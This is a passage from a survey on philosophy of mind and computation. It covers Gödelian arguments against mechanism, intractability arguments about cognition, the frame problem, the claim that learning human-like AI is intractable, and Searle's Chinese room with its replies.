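To close this gap, Penrose argued that a system that captured our reasoning would consist of axioms and rules. We could see that the axioms were true, and we would be unlikely to rely on rules that seemed fundamentally dubious to us. Chalmers objected that the system might simulate an entire brain. A formal system that matched its output would exist, but its "rules" could be as complicated as the brain itself. Putnam imagined a program the size of the New York telephone book. People could write it down without understanding it well enough to say whether it would ever print a falsehood, and Penrose's classification of the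 possibilities left out this case.

Penrose (1996) replied that he had only meant to show that such an algorithm was far-fetched. Natural selection, he argued, would not have favoured an algorithm for advanced set theory in our ancestors, and must have favoured a general capacity for understanding. This argument is about likelihood and no longer rests on a theorem. It is not strong, because selection could have favoured a general ability to learn, and nothing in Gödel's work prevents such an ability from being computable.

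### Knowing that one's own reasoning is sound

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, which most reviewers overlooked. It assumes only that we know our own reasoning is sound, and does not require anyone to inspect F and recognise that it is sound.

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures every method of proof open to me.
2. I know that my methods are sound. So, on this supposition, F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with "I am F" as an extra axiom.
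3. Then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F. Since F′ has all my methods and also has the supposition as an axiom, it should be able to derive the sentence too.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers thought this argument much better than Lucas's, but he thought it failed at step 2. With Daryl McCullough's help, he showed that certainty of one's own soundness leads to a contradiction without assuming anything about machines. A woman who is certain that her beliefs are consistent, and who always knows what she believes, can consider the sentence H, "I do not believe H". If she believed H, she would know that she did, and so would also believe the denial of H. Since she is certain that her beliefs are consistent, she concludes that she does not believe H. That conclusion is H itself,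 so she now believes H, and her beliefs are inconsistent. The contradiction in step 5 is therefore no reason to reject the supposition in step 1.

Penrose replied that the paradox disappears if the reasoner may assert only that particular computations never stop, because H is not a statement of this kind. He described an imaginary being that asserts all the true statements of this kind and no false ones, and can trust itself without contradiction. The example works, but it does not clearly rescue the argument, which has to reason from "I am F", and that is not a statement of this kind either. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that a formal version of the argument needs concepts of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability themselves, which is where paradoxes usually arise. He set out a natural system with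 such concepts, called DTK, and proved that Penrose's argument is invalid in it. Johannes Stern, in *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, showed that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation. Stern found a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but only because of a feature he considers pathological.

Penrose's argument would also prove more than he needs. Turing had described machines with an "oracle", a component that answers questions no computation can settle, such as whether any given program will stop. Penrose acknowledged that Gödel's kind of reasoning applies to these machines too, so his argument would also rule out a mind with an oracle. It therefore does not support hypercomputation, the idea that minds compute more than Turing machines can. *Martin Davis* (2025), a survey of the logician's work, describes Davis as an outspoken critic of hypercomputation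 who thought that Gödel's theorem had "nothing decisive to contribute" to the debate about minds. Penrose himself proposed that uncomputable quantum processes occur in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. According to Putnam, Penrose admits that he cannot describe a physically possible brain that would work this way.

### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could ever settle, or both. He meant an idealised mind, with unlimited time and no lapses. Suppose that some machine proves exactly what this mind can prove. The mind proves only truths, so the machine does too, and by the incompleteness theorem there is a truth that the machine cannot prove. The mind cannot prove that truth either, and cannot disprove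 it, so no human proof could settle it.

Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that no mathematical problem is unsolvable for the human mind, but he did not claim to have proved either. He accepted that a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it, though they could not prove it correct.

Koellner's first paper tests all this in a formal system with axioms for arithmetic, for truth and for what the ideal mind can prove. The axioms favor Lucas and Penrose by assuming that the ideal mind knows every truth of logic, draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows, is never wrong, and knows what it knows. William Reinhardt had proved Gödel's "either/or" in this system, but neither he nor Timothy Carlson, who continued his work, found that the axioms rule out a mechanical mind.

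| Claim about the ideal mind | Under these axioms |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the mind can prove | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some machine does so | Consistent (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows to be its equal | Contradictory (Reinhardt) |

An ideal mind could therefore know that it is a Turing machine, but not which one. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) makes the last row more precise by proving that a machine that knows only truths can know that it is truthful, or know its own program, but not both. Suppose that it knew both, and let S be a sentence that is true exactly if the machine's program never outputs S. If S were false, the program would output it, and since the program outputs only truths, S would be true. So S is true. The machine can follow this reasoning, so it outputs S, which makes S false,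 a contradiction. Alexander also constructs two machines, each with only one of these kinds of self-knowledge. The one that knows it is truthful avoids Chalmers's paradox because it doesn't know its own program and so cannot form a sentence like H.

In the richer system DTK, Gödel's "either/or" is again a theorem, and Koellner proved that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of it. Adding stronger principles about what the ideal mind can prove does not change this. These results depend on the chosen axioms, and Koellner concedes that there is little agreement on how far to idealize the mind. George Boolos, whom Feferman quotes, had the more basic worry that it is not obvious what it means to call a mind a Turing machine.

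In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) disputes the supposed limit on machines. He argues that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency in the sense intended by David Hilbert, who first asked for such proofs, namely that no actual finite proof ends in a contradiction. His method takes any given proof, measures how complex its formulas are, defines truth for formulas up to that complexity, and shows that every line is true, so "0 = 1" cannot be among them. Peano arithmetic can prove that the method always works. It still cannot prove the single sentence that Gödel used to express consistency, and Artemov does not dispute Gödel's theorem. He concludes that his result undermines the Lucas–Penrose argument. It does make the contrast between minds and machines less sharp, but Lucas could reply that people also accept the single sentence. The missing premise is a more serious problem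 for his argument.

### Thinkers who make mistakes

A person asserts a finite number of statements in a lifetime, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. Gödel's theorem can therefore apply to people only through some claim about what they could do in principle, with unlimited time and no mistakes.

Turing distinguished errors of functioning, which are hardware faults, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine working exactly as designed produces a false statement, for example by generalising from a limited sample. A brain could likewise carry out its computations perfectly and still produce false mathematical beliefs. There would then be no reason to expect those beliefs to be consistent, and Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems.

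Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that what matters is the ideal they aim at. Putnam answered that a program simulating such people would also have to revise its conclusions, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs of that kind. Lucas had anticipated this and argued that rules for revising beliefs are still rules, so a Gödel sentence exists for them too. But a program that can revise its answers can always end up with the right answer to whether a given computation will run forever, which no program can do if its first answer must stand. It outputs "yes" at once, runs the computation, and changes its answer to "no" if the computation stops. However, nobody can tell in general whether a "yes" is final.

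Chalmers preferred not to rely on human error, because he found it implausible that our grasp of arithmetic depends on our being unsound. His objections apply even to a thinker who is fundamentally sound. Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but says that Penrose's argument does not strengthen that conviction. He points out that mathematicians rely on hunches, insight and experience rather than searching through formal proofs. This is better evidence about real thinkers than any theorem about ideal ones, but it counts against exhaustive search, not computation in general.

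Gödel's theorem places only a modest limit on human beings. If a program produced a person's settled mathematical beliefs, and those beliefs were all true, the person could not prove from them alone both which program it was and that it never erred. Chalmers sees no contradiction in someone discovering the program by studying the brain, since that person would be relying on evidence from outside the program.

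## Arguments from computing time and from relevance

The idealised mind in the debate over Gödel's theorem has unlimited time, but real people decide what to believe, say or do within seconds, using a brain of limited size. A process that is computable in Turing's sense can therefore fail as an account of thinking because it would take longer than a lifetime to finish. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the time a computation takes matters to philosophy as well as to engineering.

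### How running time grows

Computer scientists judge a procedure by how its number of steps grows with the size *n* of its input. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of *n*, such as n^3, times a constant. It is exponential if adding one to *n* always multiplies the number of steps by the same factor, which is two for 2^n. On the usual definition, a problem is tractable if some procedure solves it in polynomial time.

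The philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence gives a psychological example. Suppose somebody has 60 beliefs, and some pairs fit together while others conflict. The person has to accept some beliefs and reject the rest. A pair that fits scores a point if both beliefs are accepted or both are rejected, and a conflicting pair scores a point if only one is accepted. The most coherent split has the highest score. There are 2^60 possible splits, about 1.15 billion billion, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 36 years to check them all. The table compares this with a procedure that takes n^3 steps at the same speed.

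| Beliefs | n^3 steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | 64 microseconds | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 36 years |
| 80 | 0.5 milliseconds | 38 million years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

A problem with a huge number of cases is not necessarily hard, because a procedure may not need to check them all. Suppose that some split of the 60 beliefs satisfies every pair at once. There are still 2^60 splits, but a person can find a perfect one quickly, in one pass through the pairs. The person starts by accepting any belief. Each belief that fits one already decided then gets the same verdict, and each belief that conflicts with it gets the opposite verdict. The procedure fails only when no perfect split exists and the person has to settle for the best imperfect one.

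To prove that a problem is hard, one has to rule out every fast procedure for solving it, and here mathematicians have only a conditional result. The class P contains the problems that some procedure solves in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions some procedure can check in polynomial time. Whether some split scores at least 100 is a question in NP, because adding up the score of a proposed split takes only polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time procedure for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt proved in 1998 that finding the most coherent split is NP-hard. So it has no polynomial-time procedure unless P equals NP, which few experts believe and nobody has disproved. Aaronson's *P vs. NP for Dummies* describes the open question informally as whether brute-force search is ever essentially the best possible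 method.

### The tractable cognition thesis

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist, turned this into a test for psychological theories. Van Rooij's doctoral thesis, *Tractable Cognition* (2003), and the article *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) argue that because minds are finite physical systems, people can have only those capacities that are tractable to compute. By this test, if P does not equal NP, a theory that people always find the most coherent set of beliefs is wrong, however well it fits the small problems that people solve in laboratories. Similar intractability results exist for models of planning, decision-making, belief revision and vision.

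The simplest version of the thesis equates "tractable" with "solvable in polynomial time". Van Rooij argued that this is too strict and could exclude true theories. The time needed to solve a problem may grow exponentially with only one feature of it, and that feature may be small in real life. Suppose that every fit or conflict among someone's beliefs involves at least one of ten central beliefs. There are 1,024 ways to accept or reject those ten. Once they are settled, each remaining belief can be decided separately, so 60 beliefs require about 51,000 choices and 1,000 beliefs require about a million. The time grows exponentially with the number of central beliefs but only in proportion to the total number of beliefs. Computer scientists call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable.

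*Tractability and the computational mind*, a chapter on experiments in categorisation, language and social reasoning, describes several cases in which the polynomial version of the thesis fails and the fixed-parameter version succeeds. But in one case of social reasoning, the tasks people found harder were not the ones the theory ranks as harder.

Psychologists often reply that the brain only approximates, which may well be true but explains little until somebody says what it approximates and how closely. For coherence, a fast method known since 1995 guarantees about 88 per cent of the best possible score. But two splits with nearly equal scores can disagree about most of the beliefs. A juror might reach 95 per cent of the best score and convict a defendant when the best split would mean acquittal, so the theory no longer predicts the verdict. For other problems, even getting close is NP-hard.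 Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij argued in 2011 that this is true of Bayesian models, in which people look for the most probable explanation of what they observe.

A shortcut may also work because everyday situations are easy cases of the problem. People are then solving an easier problem than the original theory described, and the theory needs to specify which cases those are. *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, by van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, looks for restrictions on the input that would make a model of how people draw analogies tractable.

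Some psychologists leave it to evolution to restrict the mind's computations to tractable ones. They propose variously that people make the best use of limited resources, that people have a toolbox of simple rules suited to their environment, or that the mind consists of many specialised parts. In each case, natural selection supposedly found the efficient design. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that these proposals only move the intractability to evolution, which then has to search for the right rules or parts. This is a fair objection to anyone who cites evolution without explaining how the design arose. But it does not rule out that evolution found a workable design, since selection needed only one that was good enough and did not have to solve the search problem in general.

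Intractability is a fault in particular descriptions of what people do, and computationalism is not tied to any one of them. Van Rooij and others argued in 2012 that rival approaches, namely heuristic theories and dynamical models, which describe thinking by equations for continuous change, also become intractable when researchers extend them beyond toy problems. These results support the view that explaining cognition is harder than the founders of computationalism assumed. Colombo and Piccinini, who defend computationalism, list the tractability of cognition first among the things the theory still has to accommodate. Van Rooij and Guest write in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that nobody yet has a tractable account of general capacities such as reasoning, planning and analogy.

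### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to express in logic what a machine must know about the effects of actions. They found they also had to state what each action leaves unchanged. In their example of a telephone call, they had to add the assumption that someone who owns a telephone still owns it after looking up a number in the directory. With 100 possible actions and 100 facts that might change, there could be 10,000 such statements. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. Logicians largely solved it in the 1990s by adopting rules under which a fact persists unless one of the actions known to change it occurs.

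Philosophers then used the name "frame problem" for a broader question, which is how a thinker can tell which of its beliefs are relevant to a situation without going through them all. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The first model pulls the wagon out but fails to consider that the bomb, which is also on the wagon, will come with it. A second model tries to work out every consequence of its actions, and it is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. A third model is supposed to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it sits still while it goes through thousands of them one by one in order to ignore them.

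Hubert Dreyfus took such difficulties as a sign that nobody could write common sense down as rules. Jerry Fodor drew a different conclusion, which was more awkward for computationalists because he had done much to develop their classical theory.

### Fodor's case against his own theory

Fodor thought that most everyday reasoning is abduction, or inference to the best explanation, in which any background belief may turn out to matter. A detective, a doctor and a person wondering why a friend is late all reason in this way. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he compared such reasoning with science, where even a fact about plants might bear on astronomy if somebody found the connection. *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) gives the full argument:

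1. Classical computation responds only to the local properties of a mental symbol, meaning which parts it has and how they are arranged.
2. Abduction depends on properties that a belief has only in relation to a whole body of belief, such as how relevant it is or how much it complicates things.
3. So classical computation is probably the wrong model for abduction, and therefore for much of ordinary thinking.
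4. Nobody has a workable alternative.

Fodor gave the example of the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, which greatly complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there. The thought is the same in both cases, and a classical theorist would say it is the same Mentalese sentence with the same parts. So its parts cannot determine how much it complicates a plan.

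Fodor saw a way round this. The machine could treat the plan and everything else the person believes as one enormous symbol. Simplicity would then be a property of that symbol's structure, and a computation could respond to it. But the machine would have to process everything the person believes to decide whether to take an umbrella. In this form the argument is about what computation can do in the time available, rather than what it can do in principle.

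He still considered computationalism the best theory of thinking available, and true of modules, which are specialised systems that consult only a limited store of information, such as the one that parses spoken sentences. He doubted only that it would ever explain the rest of the mind, and he blamed the frame problem for the slow progress of research on general reasoning.

### Replies to each premise

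Susan Schneider and Robert Wilson denied the first premise. Schneider, in *The Language of Thought* (2011), pointed out that what a symbol does in a computation depends on the program and the other symbols as well as on its own parts. For example, a program that counts how many steps of a travel plan need wind would respond to "no wind tomorrow" differently when the plan involves sailing than when it involves driving, even though the sentence is the same. This seems right, and it refutes the idea that classical computation cannot take account of context. It leaves Fodor with a weaker point, which he had already reached, that taking account of *all* the context would take too long.

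Peter Carruthers and Dan Sperber attacked the second premise, denying that ordinary abduction takes account of everything. Carruthers distinguished a process that can never use certain information from one that can use any information but consults only a little each time. The second kind of limit is enough to make a process fast, and it allows any belief to matter at some time. Sperber proposed that the mind's many modules compete for the brain's limited energy, which tends to go to processing inputs with large effects, so no central process has to decide what is relevant.

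Fodor answered both proposals. Someone who reasons by rules of thumb has to choose a rule that suits the situation, and making that choice requires abduction. Modules need something to send them their inputs. Some psychologists believe in a module for detecting people who cheat in social exchanges, but something must first recognise that a situation is a social exchange. If a specialised module does this, it too needs something to send it its inputs, and if a general process does it, the mind is not made up entirely of modules.

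This regress is less damaging than it looks. It would be serious if each choice had to be right by the standard of everything the person knows. A crude fixed rule, such as "start with whatever came to mind last", needs no judgement of relevance, though it leads to mistakes when that is the wrong place to start. People do make such mistakes, and often remember the crucial fact too late. Fodor thought that people succeed too often for such rules to explain it. Whether he was right is a question for experiments and cannot be settled by the regress argument.

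It is also unclear how slow a full search would be. Checking each of a million beliefs once is not much work, especially for a brain in which millions of cells act at the same time, but no brain could check every combination of them. Fodor's point is therefore strongest for inferences in which a belief matters only in combination with several others, and it is hard to say how many everyday inferences are like that.

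Steven Pinker, whose *How the Mind Works* (1997) had prompted the title of Fodor's book, replied in 2005. He thought that Fodor was judging what one person does in a moment by the standard of science, which many people produced over centuries. He also thought that connectionist networks offered an alternative, because many constraints in a network can act on one another at once until the whole settles into a good compromise. Fodor had already argued that networks do worse than classical machines. A unit in a network is defined by its connections, so the same belief cannot move from one theory to another and count for more in the second. In his reply to Pinker, Fodor wrote that "possible in principle bakes no bread", a line van Rooij later quoted against builders of artificial minds.

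Fodor was right that Pinker had pointed to a kind of mechanism without giving a theory of abduction. But the objection to networks assumes that a single unit stands for each belief, which most connectionists deny. The large networks of the 2020s draw on wide background knowledge without any hand-written rules of relevance, which makes the claim that nobody has an alternative much harder to defend than it was in 2000.

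If Fodor's argument succeeded, it would support the view that classical computationalism is true of less of the mind than its founders claimed. The argument does not apply to every version of computationalism, and it is not a proof. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, classes it among arguments that human thinking *may* be intractable, because Fodor never claimed that people always solve the frame problem exactly. A computational process that usually finds what is relevant would be enough to match them.

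### A proof about learning to be human

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, applied complexity theory to people who want to build minds. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves as people do and tries to obtain it by learning from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something that a person might do in it. They claim to prove that this task is intractable, even though they make it much easier than it would be in reality:

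- The examples are free of errors and bias, and Dr Ingenia can draw on as many as time allows.
- Any method of learning is allowed, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- A suitable program exists and is small enough to store.
- The method has to succeed only some of the time, and the program has to match human behaviour only slightly better than chance.

Chance here means picking a behaviour at random. If people might do any of 5 things in a situation, out of 100 possible behaviours, a random choice is human-like 5 per cent of the time. The program must do better than this. Its margin over chance may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of the length of the situation's description.

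The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either some small, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. Although the two cases are very different, a result in Hirahara (2022), *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, implies that telling them apart is NP-hard.

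Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method of learning. Anyone could give it the strings as if they were situations and the labels as if they were behaviours, and then test the resulting program on fresh strings. If the program did clearly better than chance, the first case would hold. If repeated attempts failed, the second would almost certainly hold. The method would thus solve an NP-hard problem quickly, so it can exist only if such problems have fast solutions.

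Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which resembles a human mind only until somebody tests it carefully. They do not conclude that computationalism is false, and their proof could not show this even if every step were sound, because it assumes that a computational process generates human behaviour. The proof is also compatible with the sufficiency claim, since the right computation could be enough for a mind even if nobody could find it. They argue against "makeism", the belief that if thinking is computation, people can build a thinker and will understand thinking by doing so. They want cognitive scientists to keep using computational ideas to state exactly what a capacity is, and to ask whether any creature could have it.

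Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in the proof. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), he points out that the same letter stands for two different things. In the description of Dr Ingenia's problem it stands for the pattern of human behaviour, but in the proof it stands for any pattern of strings and labels. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on arbitrary strings, and then it could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof does establish that no fast method learns *every* pattern, but computer scientists had known results of that kind since the 1980s.

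Guerzhoy shows how much the gap matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs. The mathematics would stay the same, and it would follow that machines cannot learn to recognise those images. They learned to do so in 2012, which was possible because photographs are highly structured and some kinds of network are well suited to that structure. Human behaviour is structured too. Chess players, for instance, make only moves that the rules allow.

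One possible repair is to argue that human behaviour includes almost every pattern, because a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts this as well. If the examples include the written steps, the pattern may be easy to learn. If they leave the steps out, the problem can become impossible for reasons unrelated to learning to think. For example, no method could learn to predict messages that someone encodes with a secret random key. A successful repair would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has.

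The objection defeats the theorem as a result about human minds. It does not show that learning a human-like mind from data is feasible, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it is. The forecast that accompanied the theorem needs other evidence, such as careful tests of how much present systems still differ from people, though those systems can now find proofs that mathematicians had missed.

### How safe the hardness assumptions are

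All these NP-hardness results matter only if P does not equal NP, or if a slightly stronger assumption holds, which also rules out fast randomized procedures. Guerzhoy argues that assuming this in a debate about minds may beg the question. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk, so if producing such creatures is intractable, either P equals NP or something extremely improbable happened. A third possibility is that evolution solved a particular instance quickly, since it needed to produce only the creatures it did. NP-hardness doesn't rule this out, because it concerns how the time for the worst inputs grows with problem size.

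Experts have reasonable grounds for believing that P and NP differ, but these fall well short of proof. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, lists two. The first is that many people have looked for fast procedures for NP-hard problems and failed, though according to the post this is not mathematical evidence. The second is that a fast procedure for one such problem would give fast procedures for every problem in NP, which seems too good to be true.

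The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related assumption that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem that asks whether some choice of "true" and "false" for *n* variables makes a certain kind of logical formula true. The hypothesis was that every procedure for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number *c* above zero. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which rules out only polynomial-time procedures and allows running times between polynomial and exponential. OpenAI published a refutation with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second refutation, which one of the company's AI models discovered.

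The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained on the same blog, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that the exponent in the new procedure is a multiple of n · log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than *n*, rather than a fixed multiple of *n*. The gain is tiny for any realistic problem. With logarithms to base 2, and leaving out the unknown constant, the exponent for a million variables is still about 97 per cent of *n*. Fortnow also writes, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that no version of the procedure will ever beat the methods engineers already use for such problems.

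The refutation weakens arguments that relied on the hypothesis to show *how* slow a computation must be. For example, the hypothesis implied that no method for finding a group of *k* people in a crowd of *n* who all know one another could do much better than trying every group of *k*, which takes about n^k steps. A psychologist who used results like this to argue that a model of thinking stays intractable even when *k* is small has lost that support, although the conclusion may still be true. Researchers can also no longer infer from a model's NP-hardness that it needs exponential time, but an NP-hard model still has no polynomial procedure if P and NP differ. Fortnow adds that the new procedure doesn't help with some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, and the best known procedures for these still take exponential time.

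P versus NP was still open when Fortnow wrote in November 2026. Neither answer would refute computationalism. If P equals NP and the procedures for solving NP problems are fast in practice, many models that look intractable today would become possible accounts of what brains do. If P does not equal NP, psychologists will have to keep replacing those models with ones that a brain could run.

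## The Chinese room and the question of meaning

Fodor doubted that a classical computer could find what is relevant as quickly as people do. The philosopher John Searle granted that a program could get every answer right, but argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a computer would not understand anything by running it. His thought experiment, the Chinese room, is aimed mainly at the sufficiency claim.

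### The argument

Searle had in mind a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Most people would say that he did not eat it, though the story leaves this out. Schank's program could give the same sort of answer because it had a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used the name "strong AI" for the claims that a computer running such a program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it.

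Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a pile of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second pile and then a third, along with rules in English for matching the shapes in one pile with those in another and for handing certain shapes back. They call the piles a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. In time nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and from outside both sets of answers look equally good, yet he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so a computer would not understand Chinese by running one either.

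Searle restated the argument in 1984 with three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out:

1. Programs are purely formal, which means that they specify operations on symbols by shape alone.
2. Minds have meanings. A thought is about something, such as a hamburger.
3. Form by itself is not enough for meaning.
4. So running a program is not by itself enough for a mind.

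Searle's Chinese room is meant to show that manipulating symbols by their form is not enough for understanding. Most counterexamples to the claim that running the right program is enough show only that a particular program fails, but Searle thought he could follow any program in the room and still learn no Chinese. Causey uses this point in *A Critique of Pure Computation* against the suggestion that the man in the room merely has the wrong rulebook.

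In Searle's argument, "program" can mean a text or the process in a machine that runs it. Chalmers showed this with a parody argument that following a recipe is not enough to make a cake, because recipes are purely formal, cakes are crumbly, and form is not enough for crumbliness. Baking is a physical process, though, and so is running a program. Searle can answer that he meant running programs, since he runs one in the room. But then his case against computationalism rests on the thought experiment and not on the formality of programs.

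### The man and the system

The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, the piles of symbols and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know that any of the symbols had to do with hamburgers.

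Jack Copeland found a gap in this answer, which assumes that if a person does not understand something, no part of the person does. But Copeland holds that parts of the brain solve the equations involved in catching a cricket ball, which few cricketers could solve. David Cole adds, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Chinese room, that the people outside might ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be Searle's, and his memories and opinions would play no part in producing them. If the program also answered in Korean, with a different life story, there would seem to be yet another character. So if running the program created any mind that understood Chinese, it would not be Searle's, and we could learn nothing about it from his ignorance of Chinese.

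Searle thought his critics credited this second mind with understanding only because it gave the right answers, when the dispute was over whether right answers showed understanding. He added that if having inputs, outputs and a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too. The comparison is weak, because a stomach could not go on answering new questions, but he was right that good answers do not prove understanding.

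Causey defends Searle by applying the argument again to whatever part of the man supposedly understands Chinese, then to the parts of that part, and so on. This does not work, because we accept that the man knows no Chinese only when Searle puts himself in the man's place and reports that he understands none, and nobody can do the same for a subsystem. The systems reply therefore shows that the Chinese room proves less than Searle claimed, but it gives no reason to think that anything in the room understands Chinese.

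### Pipes, cameras and other people

Suppose the program instead simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story. Searle replied by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. Neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, he said, because the pipes copy the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce thoughts.

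This reply is less secure than the original argument because it relies on our feeling that plumbing cannot think, and no longer on what Searle himself would understand. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared this to someone waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low for us to see. They also noted that no single neuron understands English, although a whole brain does, and a neuron looks no more like a thinker than a valve does. Searle allowed that materials other than neurons might produce thoughts. He considered this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll. But he could not say which properties of the brain matter, so he could not show that a good enough copy of its organisation would lack them.

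In the robot reply, the computer controls a body with a camera and arms, which connects its symbols to real objects such as hamburgers. Searle first pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

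Bishop and Nasuto defend this answer with Lerchner's argument that a robot's program is as cut off from the world as the man in the room. A camera turns light into voltages, a converter turns the voltages into numbers, and the program receives only the numbers. But the retina similarly turns light into nerve impulses, and the rest of the brain receives only those. If such indirect contact with the world rules out understanding in a robot, Bishop and Nasuto need to explain why it does not rule it out in people.

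The man's ignorance proves nothing about the robot, for the same reason that it proves nothing about the room. Fodor argued in 1980 that a man sitting in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between its symbols and the world, which leaves open whether some other link would do. More importantly, as Searle noticed, the robot reply makes a concession. If symbols need connections with the world to mean anything, then computation entirely inside a head or a machine is not enough for understanding. The reply defends the possibility of machines that understand by giving up the strict claim that computation is sufficient for understanding.

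The other-minds reply is that we judge whether people understand Chinese by how they behave, so we should judge computers the same way. Searle answered that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out whether they do. He is right, since having poor evidence about whether someone understands doesn't change whether they do.

But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty that evolution raises for Searle's answer. Natural selection acts on what animals do. If a creature that only processed symbols could behave exactly like one that understood, selection could not have favoured understanding. Searle could reply that evolution had only living tissue to work with, and that in living tissue the useful behaviour and the understanding come together. This reply is coherent, but it makes understanding a by-product of the material rather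 than part of the explanation for why we succeed in what we do.

### Storms and sums

Searle thought that computationalists were confusing simulation with duplication. A computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet, and a simulation of a fire does not burn anything down, so he saw no reason to suppose that a simulation of understanding would understand anything.

Some simulations produce the thing they simulate. A computer that imitates a pocket calculator gives real sums, and a program that imitates a mathematician and prints a valid proof has produced a proof. But a simulated storm makes nothing wet, because wetness, like digestion in Chalmers's example, depends on more than a pattern of activity. Chalmers uses "organisational invariants" to mean properties that depend only on how a system's parts affect one another, so a simulation that reproduces the system's organisation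 has them too.

Searle would not accept the calculator as a counterexample. He wrote that a computer that prints "4" in answer to "2 plus 2" does not know that "4" means 4, or that it means anything. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed that adding machines do not literally add, because people do the adding and use the machines as tools. If adding requires knowing what the numerals mean, neither a real calculator nor a simulated one adds. On either view the simulation does exactly what the calculator does, so the disagreement is about whether a calculator does anything mental.

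The storm comparison therefore does not show whether understanding is more like wetness or calculating. Copeland argued that Searle also misused the distinction between simulating and duplicating in his reply about the brain simulator. Searle was right that something that simulates a Chinese speaker need not understand Chinese just because the speaker does. By the same logic, if a man working valves simulates a network and understands nothing, the network might still understand.

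### How symbols could come to mean something

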